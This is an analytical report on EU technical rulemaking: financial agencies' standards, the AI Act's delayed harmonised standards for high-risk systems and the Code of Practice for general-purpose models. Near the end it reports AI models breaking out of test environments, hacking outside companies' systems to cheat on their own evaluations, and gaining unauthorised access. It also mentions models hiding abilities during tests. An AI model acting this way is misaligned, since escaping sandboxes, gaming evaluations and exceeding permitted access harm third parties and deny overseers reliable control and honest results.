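The ESAs also rely heavily on national supervisors. *Changes to the European financial supervisory agencies' soft law powers* (van Rijsbergen and Rogge, 2022) notes that national authorities take part in EU agencies through their management boards and staff. At ESMA, they sit on the committees that draft the standards and the board that approves them, and many of ESMA's employees are on secondment from them. This gives a small agency access to people who inspect firms every day. But a standard may also depend on which countries can spare their experts, and national supervisors can defend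 their own country's practices while writing the common rule. The dispute on EIOPA's board over insurers' credit risk shows how hard it can be for them to agree.

Building a specialised team for every subject is difficult. The EBA was already complaining of staff shortages in 2015, and the latest banking package gave it about 140 new mandates. It also began to implement DORA and the EU's crypto-assets regulation in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). In Cencig's results, lobbyists have more success on complex rules at both institutions, and at ESMA their success rises almost twice as steeply with complexity. This suggests that even a relatively expert agency depends more on outsiders when the subject is hard.

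### How closely to involve the industry

Firms can tell an agency whether a rule will work. An official at one EU agency told Beyers and Arras that industry comments provide "a real world perspective", including on consequences the drafters did not intend. Firms can also warn the agency if they will not be ready in time, as many online shops were not when the authentication rules took effect. They also hold data that the agency needs. The EBA could tie an exemption to fraud rates only because providers were able to count their fraud.

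The case against involving firms closely is that they know more but also gain from a weak rule. In the German loan records, banks' own risk figures shifted when money depended on them, so an agency should be cautious about the figures in a consultation response. Outsiders are also sometimes right when the experts are wrong, as BETTER FINANCE was about the investment labels.

Large firms may have a further advantage over small ones. In Beyers and Arras's sample, 65% of participants answered only one consultation, while 115 organisations, about 4%, answered ten or more. Companies that take part often can explain what their own systems can do, and a standard built around those systems may be expensive for smaller competitors to meet. The risk is plausible, but Cencig found no sign that bigger lobbying budgets bring more success.

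On balance, the research gives agencies equally good reason to keep consulting firms and to avoid treating the responses as a fair sample of opinion. It offers the least evidence on calibration, where a bad rule may do the most harm. A trading firm is well placed to judge whether it can block an order within a fraction of a second, but it shouldn't be the only source of evidence on how large an order is too large. The agency needs data on this that it can check itself. The records of triggered controls that ESMA, in its 2026 briefing, expects trading firms to keep would be a start. Supervisors could compare them across firms before anyone proposes a number for RTS 6.

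## The AI Act's standards for high-risk systems

When a European supervisory authority writes a technical standard, its staff write the draft and firms comment on it. For the AI Act's high-risk systems, people who work for AI companies can help write the draft as members of JTC 21, the committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021. The committee had until April 2025 to finish its standards, but by late October 2026 companies could rely on only one of them.

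### What a standard must add to Article 9

Article 9 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that develops and sells it, to run a risk-management system throughout the product's life. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for normal use and foreseeable misuse, and take measures against them until the remaining risk is "judged to be acceptable". It must also test the product against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" it has defined in advance.

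Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. In a test, the software rejects 10% of the qualified men and 13% of the qualified women. Article 9 doesn't specify whether a gap of three percentage points is acceptable, or who decides.

A standard could set a maximum gap. An inspector could check that easily, but one number would hardly suit both recruitment and the many other uses the Act covers. Alternatively, the standard could require the company to choose a maximum before the test and justify it, for instance by measuring how human recruiters treat the same applications. That is more flexible, but it leaves the company to decide how much harm to tolerate, much as RTS 6 leaves trading firms to choose their own order limits.

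The test also needs rules. If the company tested 500 qualified men and 500 qualified women, the standard error of the gap would be about 2 points, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from −1 to 7 points. A rule that prohibited only statistically significant gaps would let this software pass, and a company could make passing easier by testing fewer people. To reduce the standard error to half a point, the company would need to test about 8,100 qualified applicants of each sex.

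Someone also has to decide which gap between groups to measure. Suppose a job requires a licence that 60% of the male applicants and 40% of the female applicants hold. Software that selected every applicant with a licence and no one else would satisfy a rule requiring equal error rates, because it would make no errors, but it would break a rule requiring equal selection rates. *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026) predicts that prEN 18283, a JTC 21 draft on bias, will help determine both how companies test for bias and what counts as fair.

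Finally, a standard has to specify that the provider records which version of the system it tested, what data it used, which thresholds it chose in advance, and who accepted the remaining risk. These records matter because, for most high-risk uses, including recruitment, the provider assesses its own compliance before it sells the system. An authority that investigates a complaint two years later will depend on those records.

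Much of this is not engineering. In a letter to the Commission, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, says that CEN and CENELEC will have to make both technical choices and "broader discretionary choices" about how to design and use high-risk systems. ESMA must, at least formally, keep such discretionary choices out of its technical standards.

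### Two requests and two missed deadlines

The Commission sent its first request to CEN and CENELEC on 22 May 2023, more than a year before Parliament and Council adopted the Act. According to the Commission's revised request, the first one addressed the technical areas covered by the proposal for the law. JTC 21 therefore started from a text that the legislators were still negotiating.

The two bodies missed the deadline of April 2025. In June the Commission replaced the request with one based on the final Act and moved the deadline to August 2025, which the bodies also missed, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The Commission had found serious gaps in the drafts that February, so an extension of a few months was unlikely to be enough. Both requests cover only high-risk systems, and the Commission has not yet asked for standards on general-purpose models.

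A European standard normally goes through a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national standards body, and then a formal vote by the national members. In October 2025, the boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up the AI standards. According to the reference site Longterm Wiki, a standard due in late 2026 may skip the formal vote if the members have already voted for it at the enquiry stage. In that case, the members don't vote on the text as revised after the comments.

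The European Commission has requested standards on ten subjects. The table groups them by the article of the Act they support and gives their status in October 2026.

| Subject | Article | State |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | In development |
| Data quality, including bias | 10 | Bias draft opened for comment in October 2026 |
| Record keeping | 12 | In development |
| Information for users | 13 | In development |
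| Human oversight | 14 | In development |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 15 | In development |
| Quality management | 17 | Published in July 2026, cited on 14 October 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | In development |

CEN and CENELEC adopted the finished standard, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, and announced its publication at the end of that month. It gave companies no presumption of conformity until 14 October, when the Commission cited it in the Official Journal through Implementing Decision 2026/2274.

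CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes a standard for setting up, running and maintaining a quality management system in any sector. The standard covers how a company organises its work, so the seller of the recruitment software can now find out which procedures it needs. It will have to wait for other standards to learn how to measure the gap between men and women or decide whether it is acceptable.

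EN 18286 also suggests how long the other standards may take. Its draft went out for comment in autumn 2025, and it was cited about a year later under the accelerated procedure. At the same pace, the bias standard would be ready in autumn 2027. The risk management standard, which mostly determines what Article 9 means, may well come later.

### The Commission's review of the drafts

In February 2025, about a dozen officials from the European Commission's digital department and its Joint Research Centre reviewed every draft. The Commission described the review a year later in its reply to the Ombudsman. It often relies on outside consultants to assess standards for other laws, but it decided to use its own staff for AI.

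The officials used a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Under the checklist, a standard must fit EU law without reinterpreting it, and its wording must leave no room for arbitrary choices. Tests must be reproducible so that others can verify a company's evidence of compliance. Requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not the competence or resources of its manufacturer.

Those criteria would rule out a standard that only required companies to test for bias "appropriately". But the last criterion suits products such as toys better than management systems. Articles 9 and 17 regulate what a company's staff do, so a standard that supports them can hardly cover only the properties of the software.

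The Commission found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fit together, and their structure and scope. In its reply, it gave no examples and didn't say whether the drafts were too vague or too detailed. As a hypothetical example of standards that don't fit together, the risk management standard might refer to the accuracy standard for its tests, while the accuracy standard leaves the thresholds to the risk management standard. A company could then follow both without finding a threshold.

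The Commission concluded that ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI within an organisation, could not support Article 17 because the standard's concept of risk and overall objective differ fundamentally from those of the Act. The standard was published in 2023, and some companies already use it. Adopting it might have saved CEN and CENELEC time.

ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, which in practice means its effect on the organisation's goals. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. If the recruitment software's ranking is biased against women and no applicant ever notices, the seller's risk may be small under ISO's definition, since nobody will sue. Under the Act's definition the risk is large, because women miss out on jobs whether or not they find out why.

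BSI (2026), the British standards body, found that ISO/IEC 42001 has nothing on reporting serious incidents, communicating with authorities or a strategy for complying with the Act. Companies can select which of its data management controls to apply. The standard requires them to evaluate the organisation's performance, whereas the Act requires them to monitor the product after sale. An authority cannot presume from a company's certificate that it has met a legal duty, even if the company is well run and chose its controls sensibly.

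This seems a sound reason to reject ISO/IEC 42001 as a substitute, but it doesn't explain why a European replacement for one article took until July 2026. In finance, the rules on attack tests also started from a voluntary scheme, TIBER-EU, but authorities had designed it for much the same purpose as the law.

### Sixteen more months

Legislators postponed the duties partly because the standards were missing. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed a package to simplify the EU's digital laws (ETUC, *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12*, 2025). Part of it became the Digital Omnibus on AI.

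According to Recital 2 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), compliance was more burdensome than expected because the standards were delayed and member states were late in setting up their authorities and their arrangements for assessing conformity. Better standards alone would not have solved the member states' delays.

| High-risk systems | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
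| Uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products with their own EU safety laws, such as lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The change entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), six days before the first group of duties would have begun. Parliament had adopted its position on 16 June and the Council had approved it on 29 June, according to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). European Parliament Research gives 29 May as the date of adoption, but the Official Journal dates the regulation 8 July and published it on 24 July. Companies that had gambled on a delay saved money that others had spent earlier than necessary to prepare for August.

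The Commission had proposed that the duties begin some months after it confirmed that standards or other aids were available, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. Parliament and Council kept only the fixed dates. This makes the start predictable, and the Commission can't delay the duties by failing to declare the standards ready. But the duty in Article 9 will now apply on 2 December 2027 even if its standard is still a draft.

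The postponement also covers duties that providers could have met without a standard. A provider can make its software keep a log, or give users honest instructions, before a committee decides how to measure accuracy. The EU made the same choice when it delayed the requirement for a kill function in trading algorithms.

### Who sits on JTC 21

Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that investigates lobbying, published a report on the committee in January 2025. By the group's count, more than half of the members worked for companies or consultancies. The group argues that a few large technology firms dominate the work.

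In reply, the Commission cites a questionnaire that a task group within JTC 21 sent to members in March 2025, asking about their nationality, gender and the interests they represent. The Commission says the results show that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts.

Both counts could be right, because one puts self-employed consultants with the consultancies and the other may count them as independents. The questionnaire also covers only the people who answered it. Its results are on CEN and CENELEC's internal platform, which requires a personal login, so outsiders can't check how the task group handled either problem.

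No official figures settle the matter. The Commission holds no statistics on the membership, and the committee's list of members omits their employers. The platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert. A code of conduct restricts what participants may reveal about other participants' identities and employers. Even the newsletter that members publish to make the work more inclusive describes all ongoing projects as confidential and refers readers to their national standards body for details.

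Financial rulemaking is more open about who takes part. The EBA's consultations leave a public record, so Beyers and Arras could count who answered them. Nobody outside JTC 21 could repeat that study for the committee's own work.

The committee gives civil society a larger role than a typical EBA consultation does. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, chairs the working group that drafts the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads the task group on inclusiveness. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group, but the environmental coalition ECOS seems only to follow the work. The EU pays these four organisations about €4.2 million a year in total, but this has to cover their work on standards of every kind, from toys to construction products.

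Head counts are a poor measure of influence. An engineer whose employer pays for two days a week on a draft will probably shape it more than a volunteer who attends the monthly meeting. The Commission considers it reasonable for industry to play a central role, since the work needs technical experts and companies are the main users of the standards. As in finance, these are better reasons for letting companies help design the tests than for letting them set the acceptable level of risk.

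Corporate Europe Observatory wanted the Commission to impose rules like those for its own expert groups, including public minutes and disclosure of members' employers and consultants' clients. The Commission objects that expert group members must declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude everyone who works for an AI provider. This is a good argument against copying all the rules, but it hardly applies to publishing employers' names, which would exclude nobody. The Commission's only response on publishing names is that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

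### Two court rulings and the Ombudsman's inquiry

Two judgments of the Court of Justice explain why a private committee's membership list became a question for the EU's Ombudsman.

In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a builder in Ireland sued a supplier over crushed stone that had damaged a building. The contract referred to a harmonised standard, and the Irish Supreme Court asked the EU Court of Justice whether it could interpret a text written by a private body. The Court of Justice held that it could, because the standard formed part of EU law. It relied partly on the Commission's role, which includes "detailed monitoring" of the standards bodies' work and checking the final drafts before citation.

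*Public.Resource.Org* (2024) began when two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for copies of harmonised standards, mainly on toy safety. The Commission refused, to protect the commercial interests of the standards bodies that sell these texts. The Court ruled that there was an overriding public interest in disclosure because people must be able to read the law that applies to them.

Corporate Europe Observatory relied on both cases. In May 2025 it asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations and a working group's minutes, and the Commission answered that it held no such documents. The Observatory complained to the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, on 16 July 2025, and she opened an inquiry in September. The Commission had told the Observatory that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produced or how. Anjinho found this hard to reconcile with *James Elliott*.

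In its reply of 12 February 2026, the Commission accepted more responsibility, acknowledging a duty to monitor the work closely and to check each standard before citing it. Seven of its officials attend JTC 21 as observers, five of them from the AI Office unit that oversees how the Act is carried out. CEN and CENELEC must report every six months on their progress and on who takes part. But the Commission maintained that it may not interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the standard follows the law.

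It conceded little on openness. It argued that a draft has no legal effect until the Official Journal cites it, so the *Public.Resource.Org* judgment does not apply to drafts, minutes or agendas, and that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially. By this reasoning, EN 18286 has been part of EU law since 14 October 2026, and the Commission must disclose it to anyone who asks. On the same reasoning, the bias draft will not become part of EU law until all the choices in it are final, although people can comment on it during the public enquiry.

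In her letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Anjinho noted that the Court had ruled only on finished and approved standards and had taken no position on drafting documents. She asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission has legal means to make the standards bodies more transparent.

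Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. Her office announced the outcome two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The summary in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) credits the Commission with taking concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, meaningfully reviewing the substance and trying to involve civil society. It also encourages the Commission to press those bodies for more transparent procedures and adds several suggestions. The suggestions don't bind the Commission, which can only encourage CEN and CENELEC to follow them unless it finds a legal power to do more.

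The Commission's review of the substance is important for safety, but it is limited because the Commission can amend an ESA's draft but not a harmonised standard. If JTC 21 delivered a risk-management standard with weak rules on acceptable risk, the Commission would have to cite it, refuse it and wait for another, or write its own text.

### Common specifications and the 2026 proposal

Article 41 of the Act allows the last of these options. The Commission may adopt common specifications where, for example, the standards bodies have missed their deadline and no cited standard is likely within a reasonable time. Like harmonised standards, common specifications give a presumption of conformity.

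Two missed deadlines gave the Commission at least part of the justification it needed to use the power, but in February 2026 it said it had no plans to do so. It values standards because they reflect the state of the art and a consensus between industry and society, and it preferred to support JTC 21 and perhaps fill gaps with guidance. It would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate.

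There may also be a practical reason. A dozen officials can review drafts, but writing specifications on accuracy, robustness and human oversight from scratch would take many more, and the Commission would need to consult some of the experts who already sit on JTC 21. But waiting for a finished standard to fail is risky because the duties start on a fixed date. If the Commission rejected the risk-management standard in the summer of 2027, it could hardly draft, consult on and adopt a replacement by December. It could much more quickly write a short specification limited to the records a provider must keep and the thresholds it must define in advance, which JTC 21 could replace later.

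On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation on European standardisation to replace the one from 2012. Adach (2026) welcomed it in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* on behalf of OpenForum Europe, a think tank that promotes open technology. According to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026), the proposal aims to cut the average time for a standard from six years to four. The Commission would set clearer deadlines and clarify when it may use common specifications. Other organisations that develop standards could contribute, and companies could make wider use of outside technical specifications under defined conditions. Interim results could also help a company show that it complies.

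Clearer deadlines would probably have made little difference to the AI Act, since CEN and CENELEC missed two that were already clear. Recognizing interim results could matter more. For example, a company that tested its recruitment software under the draft bias standard could get some legal credit for it before the final vote. But companies might then build their products around a draft that the Commission had not fully reviewed, and resist any stricter final version.

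Even four years is a long time for AI. A standard requested in May 2023 would arrive in May 2027, so companies would test their newest systems with methods that experts began discussing before those systems existed. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the proposal, so it is unlikely to help much before the first high-risk duties begin in December 2027.

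## The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models

In July 2025, thirteen months after Parliament and Council adopted the AI Act, a group of outside experts finished a 40-page text on how to evaluate the most capable AI models and manage their risks. Developers of these models therefore did not have to wait for standards from JTC 21. None of the seven financial standards compared earlier became usable as quickly. But signing the text is voluntary, and companies that sign still decide how much risk is acceptable.

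### What Article 55 requires, and of whom

Under *Article 55*, as reproduced by RGPD, the provider of a GPAI model with systemic risk must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which experts try to make the model behave harmfully. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from developing, marketing or using the model, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and its hardware against attack.

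The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 computing operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*. The threshold for presuming systemic risk is a hundred times higher, at 10^25 operations. Engineers often estimate the number of operations as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the systemic-risk threshold. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on the same data needs about 1.8 × 10^25 and exceeds it.

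An official can check that number fairly easily, but it measures the computation used to train a model, not what the model can do. The Act therefore allows exceptions in both directions. A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model's particular characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk, as Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* explains. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

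The duties began on 2 August 2025. Providers of models released before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

### From the framework to the decision to release

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* has three chapters. The safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies only to models with systemic risk and turns Article 55 into ten commitments.

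A company starts by writing a framework that describes how it will assess risks, what would make a risk acceptable, and which safeguards it will add as its models become more capable. The company must also estimate when its models will reach the next level of risk. It has to approve the framework at least two weeks before releasing the model, give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval, and review the framework at least once a year.

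Before release, the company carries out a full risk assessment. Every company must consider four risks:

- The model could help people carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, or contribute to such accidents.
- People could lose the ability to reliably direct, change or shut down the model.
- The model could enable large and sophisticated cyberattacks.
- The model could manipulate large populations or important decision-makers.

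The company must also look for other systemic risks, for example to democratic processes, public mental health or non-discrimination, but it decides which of these its model poses. It then estimates how likely and how severe each harm is. The estimate can be a probability distribution or just a word such as "moderate".

For each of the four compulsory risks, the company defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do. At least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The company chooses the boundaries and explains how they keep the risk acceptable. It must include a safety margin in case testers miss some of the model's abilities or attackers get around safeguards, but the Code requires only that the margin be "appropriate".

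Suppose two companies test how well their models break into simulated corporate networks. Both put the boundary of the next tier at a success rate of 50%, and both models break into 12 of 40 networks, or 30%. The first company uses a margin of 10 percentage points, so it acts only at 40% and releases its model. The second uses a margin of 25 points, so it acts at 25% and must add safeguards before release. Both can be following the Code if they justify their margins.

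If a risk is unacceptable, the company must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, and reassess the risk before it proceeds. This is a serious commitment, but the company sets its own limit on acceptable risk and can raise it. If it does, it must record the change and the reason in its framework, where the AI Office can at least see them.

### Testing the model

During the full assessment, evaluations must be accurate, reproducible and informative about the model's behaviour outside the test. Testers must also use state-of-the-art elicitation, which means trying to bring out everything a model can do, for instance by improving its instructions, giving it more tools or training it further. Access to ordinary hacking software might raise the simulated break-in rate from 30% to 60%. Their elicitation must be at least as good as that of the attackers the company is worried about.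 Testers must also minimise the chance that the model hides its abilities because it detects the test.

The Code is less specific about the tests themselves. It requires open-ended testing but prescribes no particular benchmark, number of attempts or statistical method. It does suggest that 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, and it lists a doctorate or three years of relevant work among the possible qualifications for testers.

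Much therefore depends on the phrase "state of the art". The glossary defines best practice as the methods that providers of these models accept as best at a given time, and the state of the art as the forefront of research, which goes beyond best practice. The standard rises as the science improves, without amendments to the Code. The threat-led tests of banks adapt in a similar way. But an official who questions a past test can't look up which method was state of the art at the time, and the company may well know more about it than the official.

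Companies must also have independent outsiders evaluate the model, with two exceptions. The first is for a model at least as safe as one the company can use as a safe reference. The second is for a company that searches early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, but fails to appoint a qualified evaluator. That company can still release the model, but it must take the added uncertainty into account.

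An evaluator needs "significant domain expertise" and must not depend on the company financially or operationally. These requirements are much harder to check than the references and years of experience that DORA's attack testers need. At a workshop on 15 July 2026, the AI Office presented experts from 19 organisations with a system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence. The workshop report, which the Commission introduces in *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, gives only the Office's current views, which may change.

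The rules on access after release are stronger. Unless the exception for similarly safe models applies, companies must give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. They must not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally can't delay publishing the findings by more than 30 business days.

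The chapter's most concrete threshold concerns theft. A company must at least design its security to withstand outside attackers roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and major hacking infrastructure, but no prior access to the company. The company could test its defences by hiring a team with similar resources. It must also protect against insiders, which under the Code include AI models.

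### Reports and incident deadlines

The company describes all this in a Model Report, which it gives the AI Office by the time it releases the model. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable and what conditions would make them unacceptable. It must include all evaluation results that matter for understanding the risks, and at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Random selection prevents a company from showing only its best examples, although five will rarely reveal an uncommon failure.

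The Office may let a company that acts in good faith deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, if it provides a shorter one immediately. Companies must generally update the reports for their most capable models every six months.

Under the Code, the company may release its AI model before the AI Office has read the report, whereas a bank must wait for approval before using an internal model.

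If a model contributes to a serious incident, the deadline for a first report depends on the harm:

| Harm | First report within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model or its escape from secure storage | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

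The period starts when the company learns, or reasonably suspects, that its model was involved. The company then sends an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Near misses have no deadline of their own, though they can oblige a company to update its Model Report.

The next table separates what the Code fixes from what it leaves open.

| Subject | Fixed by the Code | Decided by the company |
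|---|---|---|
| Risks | Four that every company must assess | Which others its model poses |
| Risk tiers | Measurable, at least one not yet reached | Where the boundaries are |
| Acceptable risk | Written justification, safety margin | The limit and the size of the margin |
| Evaluations | Scientific rigour, strong elicitation | Which tests to run and how often |
| Outside evaluators | Required, with two exceptions | Whom to appoint |
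| Security | The weakest attacker to plan for | Some of the protective measures |
| Model Report | Contents and delivery date | Whether to release the model |
| Incidents | Reporting deadlines | How to correct the fault |

As with RTS 6, an official can easily check documents and dates, but the company chooses the numbers that determine how dangerous a model is allowed to be. The Code does require companies to justify those numbers to the regulator in writing.

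### How outside experts wrote the Code

Under the AI Act, the AI Office was to help draw up a code by 2 May 2025. The Office appointed independent experts to chair four working groups and invited companies, academics, civil society organisations and others to take part. Nearly 1,000 participants joined when the work started in September 2024. Three of the groups produced the safety and security chapter. Their chairs were the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Matthias Samwald and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, and they worked with six vice-chairs.

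The chairs therefore had the role that ESA staff or JTC 21 members have elsewhere. Companies commented on the drafts, and the chairs decided what to do with the comments.

The chairs worked fast, publishing drafts in November and December 2024 and March 2025. Participants had until 15 January 2025 to comment on the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), in which the chairs admitted they had not yet made all the parts fit together. For the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), they collected comments through a survey, working group meetings and separate workshops for the providers. The final text appeared on 10 July 2025, ten weeks late but about three weeks before the duties began.

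One dispute was about which risks every company had to assess. The first draft included large-scale discrimination. The third draft moved it to a list of further risks for companies to consider, and civil society groups criticised the change. The final text still leaves discrimination off the compulsory list, but it requires companies to consider five broad types of risk, including risks to fundamental rights, before deciding which are systemic. A company can conclude that discrimination by its model is not a systemic risk, but it must describe in the Model Report how it identified the risks.

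The second draft included key performance indicators (KPIs) for its measures to help show whether a company was keeping its commitments, but the final chapter has none. Fixed indicators might have become outdated quickly or encouraged companies to aim for the indicator instead of safety. Without them, though, the AI Office has to judge more of the evidence case by case.

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the third draft's safety measures with what leading AI companies had already promised or were doing. Such a comparison can help show whether a measure is practical, but not whether existing practice is safe enough.

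The Commission hired consultancies to help organise the drafting, and Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl objected that some of these consultancies had conflicts of interest because of their business interests in AI. The chairs were responsible for the text and the consultants did not write it, so the objection is less serious than it would be if a consultancy had drafted the risk tiers. But organisers can still influence which comments get attention, so the Commission had good reason to examine the consultancies' other clients before hiring them.

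### Who signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies and organisations that signed the whole Code. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, along with smaller developers such as Aleph Alpha, Cohere and Black Forest Labs. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in another way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

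Meta publicly refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list of signatories either.

A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with Article 55. A provider that follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess (*Article 55*). A company with good methods of its own may prefer this, but the Commission could ask it many questions that signatories can answer by referring to the Code.

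### What following the Code proves

A harmonised standard for GPAI models would give companies a presumption of conformity. No such standard exists, and as of October 2026 the Commission had not asked CEN and CENELEC to write one. For high-risk systems, almost three years and five months passed between the first request and the citation of the first standard. At that pace, a GPAI standard requested in January 2027 would be cited around mid-2030.

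Until then, the Code is the main way to show compliance. The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have confirmed that it is adequate for that purpose. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than other companies get. But the Code states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, and it gives no presumption of conformity. The AI Office could accept that a company had run every test its framework required and still argue that the tests were too weak to satisfy Article 55.

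This legal weakness has an advantage, because a company may have to defend the tiers it has chosen itself. If the Code gave a presumption of conformity, the company could rely on those tiers, and the AI Office would have to prove them inadequate.

The Commission can also add to these rules. The table lists its powers to do so in the GPAI articles of the Act as adopted in 2024.

| Article | Type of act | What the Commission may do |
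|---|---|---|
| 51(3) | Delegated | Amend the compute threshold and add benchmarks |
| 52(4) | Delegated | Update the criteria for designating models |
| 53(5) | Delegated | Specify how providers measure and calculate certain figures in their documentation |
| 53(6) | Delegated | Change what the documentation must contain |
| 56(6) | Implementing | Approve a code and make it generally valid in the EU |
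| 56(9) | Implementing | Set common rules if no adequate code is ready by August 2025 |
| 92(6) | Implementing | Set the procedure for evaluating models, including the choice of experts |
| 101(6) | Implementing | Set the procedure for imposing fines |

None of the four delegated powers covers how to evaluate a model under Article 55. In finance, legislators ordered an agency to draft that kind of detail. For AI models, they relied on a voluntary code, with common rules as a fallback. The Commission did not need the fallback in 2025 because the Code was ready in time. In March 2025, it used a separate power, in Article 68, to set up the scientific panel by an implementing act.

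### The AI Office's staff and advisers

The responsible unit had 36 people in late July 2026, days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Commission was expanding its staff as enforcement began, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain considers the Office's projected staffing inadequate and recommends at least 160 people to supervise GPAI by 2030.

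Thirty-six people may be enough to supervise a small number of companies. ESMA's unit for credit rating agencies was half that size at the end of 2012. But ESMA's staff did not have to keep up with products that can change substantially within months. A single evaluation under the Code may take 20 business days, and the AI Office has to judge evaluations of at least four kinds of risk from every company with a model in this category.

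The Office also has outside help. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that it has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing and evaluation. In 2025 the Commission issued a tender worth about €9 million for technical assistance with AI safety. The independent scientific panel, whose members took office in June 2026, almost a year after the Code's text was finished, can alert the Office to systemic risks. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the panel first met in person on 23 November and discussed the scope of its first work on evaluations and on risks such as loss of control and cyberattacks.

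### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information and model access, order a provider to reduce risks, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

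The European Commission still prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", in which its staff and a provider discuss how to improve the provider's methods. It held such dialogues during the first year and said it would use its formal powers where dialogue was not enough.

That point came quickly, in July, when two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Stan reports that they did so to cheat on their own evaluation. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a security test, according to Soares (2026) in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*.

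The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, to more than 30 recipients according to Agence Europe. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. The requests covered how companies protect their models, allow independent testing and monitor models after release, all of which the Code describes in detail.

On 11 September, a Commission spokesman warned that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Commission had not previously raised that possibility in public in connection with particular incidents.

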